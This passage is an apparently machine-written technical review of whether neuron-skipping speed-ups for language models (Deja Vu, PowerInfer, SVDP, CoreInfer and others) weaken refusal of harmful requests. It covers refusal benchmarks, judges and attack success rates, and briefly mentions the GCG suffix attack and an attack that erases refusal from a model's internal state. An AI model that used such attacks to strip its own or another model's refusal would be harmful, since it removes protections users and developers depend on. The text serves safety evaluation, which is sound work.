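# Do methods that skip neurons to speed up language models preserve refusal and other safety behaviours?

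## How neurons are skipped and how refusal is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token it runs its whole network, most of which consists of neurons, units that each produce one number. On any given token, many of those numbers are zero or close to it. Engineers have built methods that generate text faster by skipping such neurons. They judge these methods mostly by average accuracy on benchmarks and by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

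Developers also train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Harmful requests are a small part of what people type, so a skipping method could weaken refusal while barely changing average scores. Whether it does depends on what each neuron contributes and how the method chooses which neurons to skip.

### The feed-forward block

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which handles each token separately. The block takes in a list of numbers $x$, the model's internal state for that token, and returns another list $y$. In the older design

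$$y = W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,x).$$

The matrices hold learned weights. To compute neuron $i$'s activation, the block takes the dot product of row $i$ of $W_{\text{up}}$ with $x$ and applies a fixed activation function $\sigma$. It then multiplies column $i$ of $W_{\text{down}}$ by that activation and adds the result to its output.

Recent models have largely settled on a version with a gate, as Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, note:

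$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big).$$

Here each neuron has two rows of incoming weights, and $\odot$ multiplies their results entry by entry. If a neuron's gate value is zero, the product is zero regardless of the other row's result.

With or without a gate, the output is the sum of each neuron's activation times its outgoing column. For example, a block might have four neurons and an output of two numbers.

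| Neuron | Activation | Outgoing weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | (1, 0) | (2.0, 0) |
| 2 | 0 | (3, −2) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | 0.1 | (−1, 4) | (−0.1, 0.4) |
| 4 | 1.5 | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) |

The output is (1.9, 1.9). Removing neuron 2 leaves it unchanged, whatever that neuron's outgoing weights. Removing neuron 3 changes it to (2.0, 1.5). Neuron 3 has a twentieth of neuron 1's activation, but removing it lowers the second output by about a fifth because its outgoing weights are large. *Activation Sparsity with Weight Approximation for Faster LLM Decoding on Offloaded Weights* (Kim, Durvasula and Vijaykumar, 2026) gives the size of the error from omitting one neuron as $|a_i|\,\lVert w_i\rVert$, the activation's magnitude times the length of the outgoing column. When a method omits many neurons, their errors add up and may cancel or reinforce each other, depending on their directions.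 Most methods rank neurons by activation alone, which works well in practice but is not optimal.

### Why leaving neurons out saves time

A model reads all the tokens in a prompt in parallel, and the speed of arithmetic limits how fast it can do this. It then generates its response one token at a time. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe generation as memory-bound, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each new token. The chip performs only about two arithmetic operations per byte fetched, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), so its arithmetic units are mostly idle.

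The minimum time per token is the size of the model's weights divided by the speed at which the chip can read them. Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, takes up 15.23 GB, and NVIDIA's L4 chip can read 300 GB per second, so the minimum is about 51 milliseconds. Chen (2026) measured 62 milliseconds in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*. The feed-forward block accounts for roughly 407 of the 470 MB in each layer of that model, so a method that avoided loading half of the block's neurons would reduce the data read per layer by more than 40%.

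The saving shrinks on faster hardware. On an H100, a chip with eleven times the L4's bandwidth, Chen found that generation used only 27% of that bandwidth, partly because starting each of the many small operations takes time. The saving also shrinks when a server handles many users together, because one fetch of the weights serves all of them and their tokens need different neurons. Skipping is therefore most useful for one person running a model on a small machine. Kim and colleagues tested an extreme case, with Llama-3.1-8B's weights in ordinary computer memory instead of on the graphics card. Each token took 1.16 seconds, 97% of it spent moving weights. Leaving out 40% of the weight columns (a sparsity level of 40%) made generation 1.62 times faster and raised perplexity by less than 8%. At 70% sparsity, generation was 3.17 times faster, but perplexity rose sharply.

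### Exact zeros and merely small numbers

The activation function $\sigma$ determines whether a block has neurons that can be skipped without changing its output. ReLU, the simplest choice, returns $\max(0, z)$, so every negative input becomes exactly zero. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that a mean of 92.73% of feed-forward activations were zero in Nemotron-H-8B, an NVIDIA model that uses squared ReLU. The share never fell below 91.76% over 256 batches of text.

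Training can increase the share of inactive neurons. Cetin and colleagues penalised non-zero activations while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 5,632 neurons per block. Fewer than 30 neurons per block were active on average in the trained model, with almost no loss on benchmarks. But within a layer, the token that activated the most neurons often activated more than ten times the mean. Fragments of web addresses activated the fewest, while informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most. A limit on active neurons that suits the typical token can therefore be far too low for an unusual one.

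Most current models use SiLU or GELU instead of ReLU because these smoother functions give small but consistent gains in quality. For an input of −3, ReLU returns 0, SiLU about −0.14 and GELU about −0.004. A block that uses SiLU or GELU therefore has many small activations but almost no exact zeros, so a skipped neuron usually has a small, nonzero activation, like neuron 3 in the table.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) tested how many neurons models in the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families can skip without losing much accuracy. Their paper, *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, was presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. Their rule keeps the largest activations until their absolute values add up to a chosen fraction of the total, and sets the rest to zero. In the four-neuron example, the total is 3.6, and neurons 1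 and 4 are enough to reach 95% of it, so the sparsity level is 50%. For each model, they looked for the critical sparsity, the highest level at which it keeps at least 99% of the accuracy of the dense model (the original, with every neuron computed).

Critical sparsity tended to rise with model size. It was highest for the activations that leave the middle of the block, which are the ones in the table, and at larger sizes instruction-tuned models tolerated more sparsity than pretrained ones. It also varied a good deal between tasks. In one setting, the critical sparsity of LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in a whole text over several passes, was 83% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical sense, and 51% on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. Szatkowski and colleagues take this as a warning about calibration data, the text engineers use to tune a skipping rule, because a rule that is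 harmless on one kind of text may do damage on another. Their nine main tasks cover common sense, reading and factual knowledge but not refusal, so the critical sparsity of refusal could be above or below the published figures.

### Exact and approximate, dynamic and static

*ProSparse* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of using zeros to skip computation. Exact skipping computes the gate in full, then omits the remaining work for neurons where ReLU returned zero. This leaves the model's output unchanged, so refusal is unchanged too. The method cannot skip the gate, which is about a third of the block's computation.

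Approximate skipping avoids that drawback but introduces errors, so the safety question concerns only this kind of skipping. One form drops activations that are small but not zero. Another uses an activation predictor, a calculation that takes little compute, often a small neural network, and predicts which neurons will be active before the block computes them. The predictor can cause errors even in a ReLU model. If it marks neuron 4 in the table as inactive, the output changes from (1.9, 1.9) to (1.9, 0.4). Neuron 4 is then a missed neuron, and the predictor's recall, the share of truly active neurons that it keeps, is two out of three.

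Song and colleagues replaced the smooth activation function in LLaMA2-7B with ReLU and trained the model further, until 89.32% of its activations were zero. Its benchmark scores stayed close to the original's. If a model converted this way refuses less than the original, the cause may be the extra training rather than the skipped neurons.

These methods all use dynamic sparsity, which means they skip a different set of neurons for each input but keep every weight available. Static pruning permanently removes weights, neurons or layers. The difference matters for rare behaviour because static pruning may delete a neuron that responds only to harmful requests and so appears useless on ordinary text. A dynamic method keeps that neuron and can still use it for a harmful request, provided that the selection rule picks it. Results on pruned models are therefore indirect evidence about dynamic methods.

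Four selection rules recur in the literature:

- A learned predictor guesses the active neurons from the block's input, as in the systems Deja Vu and PowerInfer.
- A threshold drops every activation below a set magnitude, as in CATS and TEAL.
- A prompt probe notes which neurons respond while the model reads the prompt and uses only those for the answer, as in CoreInfer, a system that *SelectInfer* (2026) builds on.
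- Fewer experts: some models split the feed-forward block into many smaller blocks, or experts, and use a few per token (8 of 128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B), and an operator can lower that number further.

### Testing refusal

A refusal test starts with a list of harmful requests, such as the commonly used AdvBench, which has 520. The tester sends each request to the model, sometimes with an added attack, which is text designed to get round the refusal training. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Researchers use this name even when the prompt contains no attack.

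Measuring refusal requires a way to decide whether a reply counts as a refusal or an answer. The simplest is keyword matching, which counts a reply as a success for the attacker if it contains none of a list of phrases such as "I cannot". *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses this method, with a separate phrase list for each model family. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) shows that keyword matching errs in both directions, because some replies contain neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content, and others open with a refusal and then give the harmful answer. The alternative is a judge, which can be a classifier trained on labelled examples, such as Llama Guard or the HarmBench classifier, or a general language model with written instructions. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*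 (2024) adds a judge that scores willingness and capability separately, because a model may agree to help and then produce nothing useful.

The choice of judge can change the result. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight evaluators the same replies from two Llama models under GCG, an attack that appends a computer-optimised string to each request. A human annotator counted 4.2% successes for one model and 5.0% for the other, while the evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Keyword matching missed 7 of the 48 replies that the annotator marked as successes and added 27 that the annotator had rejected. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 and added 6. Two evaluators disagreed about which model was weaker. The only annotator was the paper's first author, so the human labels are just a reference point. When Wan and colleagues used a much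 stronger attack, which erases refusal from the model's internal state, the measured success rate rose by at least 58 percentage points under all eight evaluators. A collapse of refusal will therefore show up under any judge, but a shift of two or three points may be an artefact of the judge.

A model that skips too many neurons starts to produce nonsense, which can be scored as unsafe. *REFLECTOR* (2026) notes that keyword matching counts a reply of "####" as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. Trained judges also make this mistake. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), Llama Guard marked 73% of degenerate replies (such as a single repeated word) as unsafe, compared with 16% of other replies. Excluding degenerate replies lowered one fine-tuned model's attack success rate, measured without any attack, from 19% to 0.5%.

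A judge that looks for usable harmful content can also score nonsense as safe, because nonsense contains none. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts the replies of pruned models into genuine refusals, incoherent failures and compliance. With half their weights removed, the models complied less often because they produced much more incoherent output. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, found something similar in intact models given harmful requests in an encoded form. Harmful answers fell from 22.87% to 0.13%, which would look like a large gain in safety in a yes-or-no count, but in 65.60% of cases the model had not understood the request. For example, one model answered a request about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*.

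The last measurement is over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and OR-Bench has 80,000, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026). Refusal rates on harmless and unsafe prompts need to be read together, because a drop in over-refusal can look like an improvement even when the model also refuses fewer unsafe prompts. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), a Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After some of its layers were removed and it was retrained, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

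### Two hypotheses

The simplest expectation is that skipping neurons weakens refusal at about the same rate as a model's other behaviours, because skipping adds error to every computation. If so, the usual benchmarks are an adequate check, since refusal will hold as long as accuracy does.

One might instead expect refusal to fail before other abilities as more neurons are skipped. Developers tune skipping rules on ordinary text, in which harmful requests are rare, and earlier research has traced refusal to a single direction in the model's internal state and to a small set of safety neurons. A rule could easily skip such a small, rarely used mechanism by mistake. But if the safety neurons respond strongly to a harmful request, a rule that keeps the largest activations will skip them last.

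Work on quantization, which stores every weight with fewer bits but skips no neurons, gives some reason to doubt that compression always harms general ability and safety behaviour equally. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compares shifts in safety behaviour with the loss of general ability, measured by how well each compressed model predicts the original's harmless replies. Of three models, Llama-3.2-3B lost the least ability at 4 bits but showed the largest shift in safety behaviour when it was free to begin its own reply. The study ran no task benchmark, so the comparison relies on that one measure of ability. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), instruction-following, refusal and willingness to deceive also degraded independently of each other. Neither result establishes whether skipping neurons has similar effects.

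To tell the two hypotheses apart, an experimenter would raise the sparsity level step by step and measure accuracy, refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal, and the share of incoherent replies on the same model. If skipping neurons damages refusal and accuracy evenly, refusal should stay near the dense model's level up to the critical sparsity and then decline together with accuracy. If refusal declines first, coherent, harmful answers will become clearly more common at some sparsity levels where accuracy is still within 1% of the dense model's. A control that skips enough random neurons to cause an output error of the same size would help with interpretation. If refusal disappears early there too, it is fragile under any disturbance, and a better rule for selecting neurons would not be enough to preserve it.

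## Learned predictors: Deja Vu, PowerInfer and LLM in a Flash

In a ReLU model, a learned predictor changes the output only when it marks an active neuron as inactive, which removes that neuron's contribution. The opposite mistake just wastes a little time, because the block computes the inactive neuron and gets zero. Whether such a system preserves refusal therefore depends on how many active neurons it misses when the prompt is a harmful request, and on how much those neurons matter to the reply.

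### How Deja Vu works

In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) set out the design that several later systems follow. They first tested whether a model needs only some of its neurons for a given input. They ran Meta's 2022 OPT models twice on each input, recording which neurons and attention heads (the parallel units of the attention part) produced large outputs in the first run, then using only those in the second. Results barely changed when the second run left out up to 95% of the feed-forward neurons and 80% of the heads. The neurons needed varied from input to input.

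That experiment saves no time, because it needs a full run to find out what to skip. To find the neurons cheaply, Liu and colleagues treated the task as a search. A neuron's activation is large when its incoming weights point in roughly the same direction as the block's input, so the system has to find the weight rows that best match the input. Two standard search programs took more than 4 and more than 10 milliseconds to do this, while computing the whole block took 0.2. They therefore trained small neural networks to do the search, as follows:

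1. Run the dense model on sample text and save each block's inputs and activations. Label a neuron active for a given input if its activation reaches a threshold $t$, and inactive otherwise.
2. For each block, train a network with two layers of weights to predict these labels from the model's internal state.
3. During generation, run the predictor one layer ahead, while the chip is still busy with the current layer.
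4. When the chip reaches the next layer, load and compute only the neurons that the predictor has chosen.

Predicting ahead works because the internal state changes slowly. Each block adds its output to the state instead of replacing it, and the addition is small compared with the existing state. In OPT-175B, the cosine similarity between the states of neighbouring layers is about 0.99 from the second layer onwards, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Without predicting ahead, the model would have to run the predictor before it could compute each layer, and the delay could cancel the time saved by skipping neurons.

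The state still has to be fairly recent. When Liu and colleagues chose every layer's neurons from the model's initial representation of the token, which contains nothing about the surrounding text, accuracy fell even at 50% sparsity. This is relevant to refusal because the harm in a request usually comes from how its words combine.

Deja Vu trained its predictors on 500 random texts from C4, a large collection of web pages. Average accuracy on OPT-175B did not drop until 75% sparsity, and at about that level generation was 1.8 to 2 times faster than with NVIDIA's optimised software. A separate test computed attention in full and skipped 85% of the feed-forward neurons. The score on PIQA stayed at 80.96%, WinoGrande went from 72.61% to 72.06%, and perplexity on C4 rose from 7.72 to 7.74. For BLOOM, another open model, Deja Vu skipped only 30% of the feed-forward neurons, because BLOOM's activation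 function leaves fewer of them inactive.

### Why a predictor's accuracy can mislead

Liu and colleagues evaluate their feed-forward predictors by validation accuracy, the share of active-or-inactive predictions that are correct on held-out data. Accuracy was over 99% in the early layers and fell to about 93% in the last ones. When few neurons are active, recall (the share of active neurons that the predictor identifies) can be much lower than accuracy.

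Each block of OPT-175B has 49,152 neurons. Suppose 5% of them, or about 2,458, are active for a given token. The table compares three hypothetical predictors.

| Predictor | Active neurons missed | Inactive neurons computed | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks every neuron inactive | 2,458 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| Makes few errors, all of them misses | 492 | 0 | 99% | 80% |
| Misses 5% of active neurons, adds 7% of inactive ones | 123 | 3,269 | 93% | 95% |

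In the example, the least accurate predictor does the least damage. A predictor with 93% accuracy can have any recall from 0% to 100%, depending on how many of its errors are missed active neurons and how many are inactive neurons marked as active. Deja Vu's predictors clearly did not mark everything inactive, or the benchmark scores would have collapsed. They also had room for error, because at 85% sparsity the block computes 7,373 neurons, three times as many as the 2,458 in the example. But we can't work out from the published accuracy how many active neurons they missed.

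The fall in accuracy from 99% in early layers to 93% in late ones also doesn't necessarily mean that the early predictors were better. Song, Mi and colleagues (2024) found in *PowerInfer* that less than 1% of neurons were active in the first 24 layers of OPT-30B. In those layers, a predictor that marked every neuron inactive would be over 99% accurate. If OPT-175B has a similar pattern, some of the difference between early and late layers reflects how many neurons are active.

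In the example, a recall of 95% still misses about 123 active neurons per layer for each token, or roughly 11,800 across the model's 96 layers. Losing them may be harmless if they are barely active, but recall can't show whether they are, because it counts every active neuron equally. Recall is also averaged over tokens, so it can hide poor results on rare inputs. If harmful requests made up one token in a thousand of the test text, and recall on them were only 50%, overall recall would drop from 95% to 94.96%.

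### PowerInfer and the size of the predictor

PowerInfer runs a large model on a home computer whose graphics card (GPU) has too little memory to hold it. Song and colleagues counted activations over about a million tokens of Wikipedia and found that, in a single block of OPT-30B, 26% of the neurons accounted for 80% of activations. PowerInfer keeps these frequently active, or "hot", neurons on the graphics card and leaves the rarely active, or "cold", ones in ordinary memory, where the computer's main processor (CPU) computes them. On a PC with an RTX 4090 card, this made generation 7.23 times faster on average than llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally.

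PowerInfer's hot-cold division determines where a neuron's weights are kept, and a separate predictor determines whether to compute the neuron for the current token. The system computes a cold neuron if the predictor marks it as active and skips a hot one if the predictor marks it as inactive. This matters for safety because a neuron that responds only to harmful requests would almost certainly be cold, and would be lost if PowerInfer dropped all cold neurons.

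So the risk again lies in the predictor. The predictors for OPT-175B need about 27 GB of graphics card memory, more than the 24 GB on an RTX 4090. Song and colleagues found that shrinking a predictor from 480 to 320 MB was enough on its own to lower its accuracy from 92% to 84% and the model's WinoGrande score from 72.77% to 67.96%. They report accuracy but not recall, so we cannot tell how many additional missed neurons caused the drop.

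Song and colleagues solved this by fitting the predictor's size to each layer. Layers with few active neurons get a small predictor, and the others get a larger one. They adjusted the sizes until the model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, was within 0.1% of the original model's. A predictor that missed neurons needed only for harmful requests could easily pass this check.

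With the resized predictors, losses were mostly small. The average over five benchmarks rose from 40.21% to 40.48% for OPT-13B and fell from 51.73% to 50.79% for a ReLU version of LLaMA2-13B, which lost more than two points on PIQA.

Song and colleagues argue that the neurons their predictors miss hardly matter. In OPT-7B, they found that mispredictions changed the output by only about 0.4% compared with dense computation, as measured by cosine similarity. This is plausible because the neurons closest to the boundary between active and inactive are the hardest to classify and also contribute the least.

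But the argument is weaker for a neuron that was almost never active in the training text. With few or no examples of it being active, the predictor could learn to mark that neuron inactive every time, even on the rare input that activates it strongly. An average output change of 0.4% does not rule this out.

### LLM in a Flash and deliberate over-prediction

*LLM in a flash* (Alizadeh, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2023) addresses a more extreme case, a model about twice as large as the device's available memory. Its system keeps the attention weights in memory and reads feed-forward neurons from flash storage when it needs them. Reading from flash is slow, so each unnecessary neuron adds delay. The researchers still chose to read many more neurons than necessary, so that the system would miss fewer of the ones it needs.

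LLM in a Flash trained each predictor on 10,000 C4 samples with a loss that balances active and inactive neurons, so that a predictor could not do well by marking nearly every neuron inactive. Each predictor takes the output of the current layer's attention as input, whereas Deja Vu uses an earlier state. This leaves less time to look ahead but makes the predictions more accurate. In the last four layers of OPT-6.7B, which have the most active neurons, the predictor's middle layer is eight times as wide as elsewhere.

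The resulting predictors averaged 5% false negatives and 7% false positives. If these are percentages of the active and inactive neurons respectively, they agree with the threefold over-prediction that Alizadeh and colleagues report. OPT-6.7B has 16,384 neurons per block, and they found that an average of 3.3% of them, about 541, were active. Missing 5% of these loses 27 neurons, and wrongly including 7% of the others adds about 1,109, so the system loads about 1,620 neurons, three times the number that are active. Recall is therefore about 95%. Accuracy is 93%, lower than the 96.7% that a predictor would reach by marking every neuron inactive.

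An operator can adjust over-prediction by changing the score at which the predictor counts a neuron as active. For Persimmon-8B, raising this cut-off from 0.5 to 0.65 reduced the number of neurons to load and lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 67.26% to 66.41%. Lowering the cut-off would increase recall but make the model slower. This would be the obvious remedy if missed neurons turned out to weaken refusal, although nobody has established how much recall is needed to preserve refusal.

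Predictor size mattered here too. A ReLU version of Falcon-7B scored 54.17% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, but 50.74% with the smallest predictors and 53.16% with the largest. OPT-6.7B lost only half a point.

Alizadeh and colleagues measured the effects of Llama 2's conversion to a sparser activation function and of the predictors separately. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the original model scored 41.8, the converted model 38.96, and the converted model with predictors 38.63. Nearly all of the loss came from the conversion, so a refusal test would need to compare the same three versions to separate the two effects.

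LLM in a Flash also notes that this model's gate can serve as the predictor, which makes the skipping exact. Keeping all the gate weights in memory raised the memory requirement to 65% of the model's size, from roughly half with learned predictors.

A model can score about the same on benchmarks with predictors and still write different text. Given the opening "Once upon a time there was a", OPT-6.7B wrote about a sad little girl whose father was in Iraq. With predictors, it wrote about a rich man who met a beggar. Both are acceptable stories, but if the prompt were a harmful request, a change of this size could determine whether the model refuses or answers, and a multiple-choice test would not detect it.

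### Newer predictors

*SVDP* (Serbin, Koshkin and colleagues, 2026) builds a predictor without training a network. It approximates the large gate matrix by the product of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that $ABx$ roughly estimates every neuron's gate value with little computation. It computes neuron $i$ only if the estimate exceeds that neuron's threshold, $\tau_i$. An earlier system, SparseInfer, also avoids training and predicts by comparing only the signs of numbers.

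The way that Serbin and colleagues set the thresholds addresses the main weakness of accuracy as a measure. They minimise a cost that counts only missed neurons and weights each miss by its effect on the block's output:

$$C=\sum_i \lVert w_i\rVert^2 \sum_{t\,:\,i\text{ skipped}} a_i(x_t)^2.$$

Here $a_i(x_t)$ is neuron $i$'s activation on token $t$ of the calibration data, and $w_i$ is its column of outgoing weights. The procedure starts with low thresholds, so it misses very little, then repeatedly raises whichever threshold adds least to the penalty until it reaches the desired sparsity. This keeps recall high for neurons with a large effect and lowers it where misses matter little.

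But the procedure measures the effect of skipping a neuron only on its calibration data, about 20,000 tokens from the training sets of maths, science, reading and coding benchmarks. If a neuron is inactive throughout that text, skipping it has no measured effect, so the procedure can raise the neuron's threshold to its highest estimate on the text. The model would then still compute the neuron if a harmful request drove its estimate above that level, but would skip it if the request activated it only moderately. This does not show whether the neurons behind refusal are inactive on the calibration text.

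SVDP also reduces the computation wasted when the predictor keeps too many neurons. It computes the gate for every neuron the predictor keeps, discards those whose true gate value is zero, and only then does the other two thirds of the work. The later steps can therefore skip about 90% of the neurons even if the predictor skips only half. SVDP cannot recover neurons the predictor wrongly skips, because it never computes their gate values.

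Serbin and colleagues compared several predictors on one model, the ReLU version of LLaMA2-7B from ProSparse. They trained the Deja Vu predictors with Deja Vu's published settings and used PowerInfer's recommended predictors. The table gives scores in per cent. TriviaQA asks factual questions, and HumanEval and MBPP ask for short programs.

| Predictor | ARC-Easy | TriviaQA | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of eight tests | Speed-up |
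|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense) | 75.42 | 62.94 | 17.68 | 22.59 | 38.92 | 1.00× |
| Deja Vu | 75.21 | 60.78 | 2.44 | 1.54 | 33.38 | 1.64× |
| PowerInfer | 74.54 | 61.10 | 15.85 | 21.15 | 37.93 | 1.63× |
| SVDP | 75.34 | 62.74 | 17.68 | 22.07 | 38.78 | 1.64× |

With the Deja Vu predictors, the model answered the science questions in ARC-Easy as well as before, but it solved only 4 of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, down from 29. Its arithmetic also got worse, though by less. Testing on ARC-Easy alone would not have revealed either loss.

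There are at least two possible explanations. One is that programs are long and a single wrong token can ruin them, so small errors are more likely to do damage. Serbin and colleagues note that long answers are the most sensitive to skipping. Another is that the Deja Vu predictors learned from 500 general web texts, which probably contained little code. This second explanation would be more troubling for refusal, because such texts probably also contain few harmful requests and no examples of a chat model declining them. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it does not prove that 500 texts are too few for OPT-175B, which is a different model.

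Another experiment suggests that the choice of calibration text matters only moderately for SVDP. Serbin and colleagues calibrated it on Chinese exam questions and tested it on seven English benchmarks. The average score fell from 39.76% with matched calibration data to 39.09%, and the HumanEval score fell from 17.68% to 15.85%. These results are encouraging because the calibration text was in another language and contained few if any programs. The effect may be limited because the predictor comes largely from the model's own weights.

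SVDP can substantially weaken one ability while leaving the average score almost unchanged. At its most aggressive setting on TurboSparse-Mistral-Instruct, a sparse instruction-tuned model, the average fell by less than one point, but TriviaQA fell from 48.58% to 39.21%. ARC-Easy did not change and HumanEval improved. Results were worse on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which uses SiLU and so has almost no activations that are exactly zero. With only 25% predicted sparsity, HumanEval fell from 60.98% to 49.39%.

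*NeuroPrefetcher* (Dhar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to models that do not fit in memory. It sets small activations to zero, records which neurons remain active on WikiText-2 text, and groups the results into 512 stock patterns. After the first layer, a single predictor selects stock patterns for all 31 later layers at once. The system can then start fetching weights early, and it needs to fetch only the 15–18% of neurons that the previous token did not use. On a small NVIDIA computer with too little memory for Mistral-7B, it generated 3.22 tokens per second, compared with 0.34 for llama.cpp.

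The predictor chose the right stock pattern about 99% of the time, and Dhar and colleagues attribute nearly all of the lost quality to the patterns themselves. Accuracy here means picking the right pattern, and even the right pattern can miss active neurons because it is only an approximation. A neuron that appears in none of its layer's patterns never contributes while the layer runs sparsely, so for that neuron the method amounts to static pruning. Because the patterns come from Wikipedia text, neurons that respond mainly to harmful requests could plausibly be missing from all of them, although no one has checked.

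With the first 20 of the 32 layers running densely, Mistral-7B kept 95–96% of its dense accuracy on HellaSwag and Llama-3-8B kept 92–93%. Quality fell as more layers became sparse. The fastest setting at 62% sparsity, on a device with 11.9 GiB available, ran only 14 layers densely.

### Choosing neurons from the prompt

The systems described so far choose neurons again for each token. *CoreInfer* (Wang, Vahidian and colleagues, 2024) chooses them once per prompt, without a predictor network. While the model reads the prompt, CoreInfer records each token's most strongly active neurons in every layer. It then keeps the neurons recorded most often (20% in one setting) and uses only those for the whole answer. SelectInfer builds on this approach, so the same questions apply to it.

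The method relies on the set of useful neurons staying much the same. Wang and colleagues found that extending a 256-token text with 64 tokens of coherent continuation changed only 6% of the chosen neurons. They also found that news articles on the same topic, such as sport or business, shared many chosen neurons, while articles on different topics had clearly different sets.

The second finding suggests that a change of subject could cause problems, because the new subject needs neurons that the old set lacks. If the software chooses neurons again whenever the user sends a message, the damage should be limited, although the earlier text would still affect the choice if the software tallies the whole conversation. If it keeps the first set, or if the subject changes in the middle of an answer, the missing neurons stay off for the rest of the conversation or answer. A model restricted to neurons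 chosen for the harmless start of an answer might then be unable to stop when it reaches dangerous material, as a dense model can. Wang and colleagues' stability experiments used continuations on the same subject, so they do not show whether this happens.

Counting how often neurons are listed creates a related problem within a single prompt. If a prompt has 290 tokens of harmless story followed by a 10-token harmful request, a neuron that responds strongly but only to the request appears on 10 lists, while one that responds to a third of the story appears on about 97. The first neuron could easily be left out of the final set, however strong its response.

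The neurons CoreInfer chose kept changing until a text was more than about 100 tokens long, and many requests in refusal tests are a single sentence. For short prompts, CoreInfer instead finds the group of training texts closest in meaning to the prompt and uses the neurons most often active in that group. If the training texts include no harmful requests, the neurons used for a harmful prompt will come from a similar but harmless subject.

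Serbin and colleagues' comparison included GRIFFIN, another method that fixes its choice of neurons after reading the prompt. At 50% sparsity, its TriviaQA score fell from 62.94% to 35.74%, while its ARC-Easy score fell by less than three points. TriviaQA answers are short, so a change of subject is unlikely to be the cause. The neurons needed to recall a fact may not be prominent while the model reads the question. The same could be true of the neurons a model needs to write a refusal, as opposed to those it needs to recognise a harmful request.

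### What the papers tested

The quality tests for the five systems with per-token predictors were as follows.

| Source and system | Models | Tests of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Deja Vu | OPT, BLOOM | Perplexity; CB, COPA, LAMBADA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, RTE, WinoGrande |
| Song and colleagues, PowerInfer | OPT, Falcon, ReLU versions of LLaMA2, Bamboo | PIQA, WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge, MMLU, GSM8K |
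| Alizadeh and colleagues, LLM in a Flash | OPT, Falcon, Persimmon, Phi-2, Llama 2 | Perplexity; ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU; sample texts |
| Serbin and colleagues, SVDP | Sparse versions of LLaMA2, Mistral and Qwen2; Qwen2-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA, ARC, HumanEval, MBPP, GSM8K, BBH, CMMLU |
| Dhar and colleagues, NeuroPrefetcher | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | Perplexity; HellaSwag |

These tests cover common sense, reading, knowledge, mathematics and programming, but not refusal. Song and colleagues also evaluated PowerInfer on prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, but they used them to measure speed.

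The earliest results, from Deja Vu, used OPT and BLOOM, which learned to continue text and were not trained to refuse harmful requests. The dense models had no trained refusal to lose, so a refusal test could not have shown that Deja Vu removed it. The finding that accuracy holds up to 75% sparsity therefore provides no evidence about refusal, however good the predictors were. Serbin and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, which may well refuse some requests, but they tested only general abilities.

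The papers that introduced Deja Vu, PowerInfer and LLM in a Flash do not test whether a language model with a learned activation predictor still refuses harmful requests, and there appears to be no such test published elsewhere. This gap is more serious because programming ability collapsed under the Deja Vu predictors, which shows that missed neurons can nearly destroy one ability while leaving another intact. That result does not show that refusal would be lost.

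A fairly simple experiment could test whether refusal falls before accuracy does as the predictor's cut-off changes. It would use a ReLU chat model, for which exact skipping provides a clean baseline, and record recall separately on harmful and ordinary prompts.

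## Damage hidden by averages: rare images and arithmetic

Steady average scores like Deja Vu's can hide failures on particular inputs. Studies of pruned image classifiers and of dynamic sparsity in language models have examined such failures. None measured refusal, but they give some idea of which harmful requests a sparse model might mishandle.

### Images on which pruned and unpruned models disagree

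In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned classifiers trained on three image collections. The largest, ImageNet, has 1,000 classes. They used magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero, and did it gradually during training so the rest of the network could adjust.

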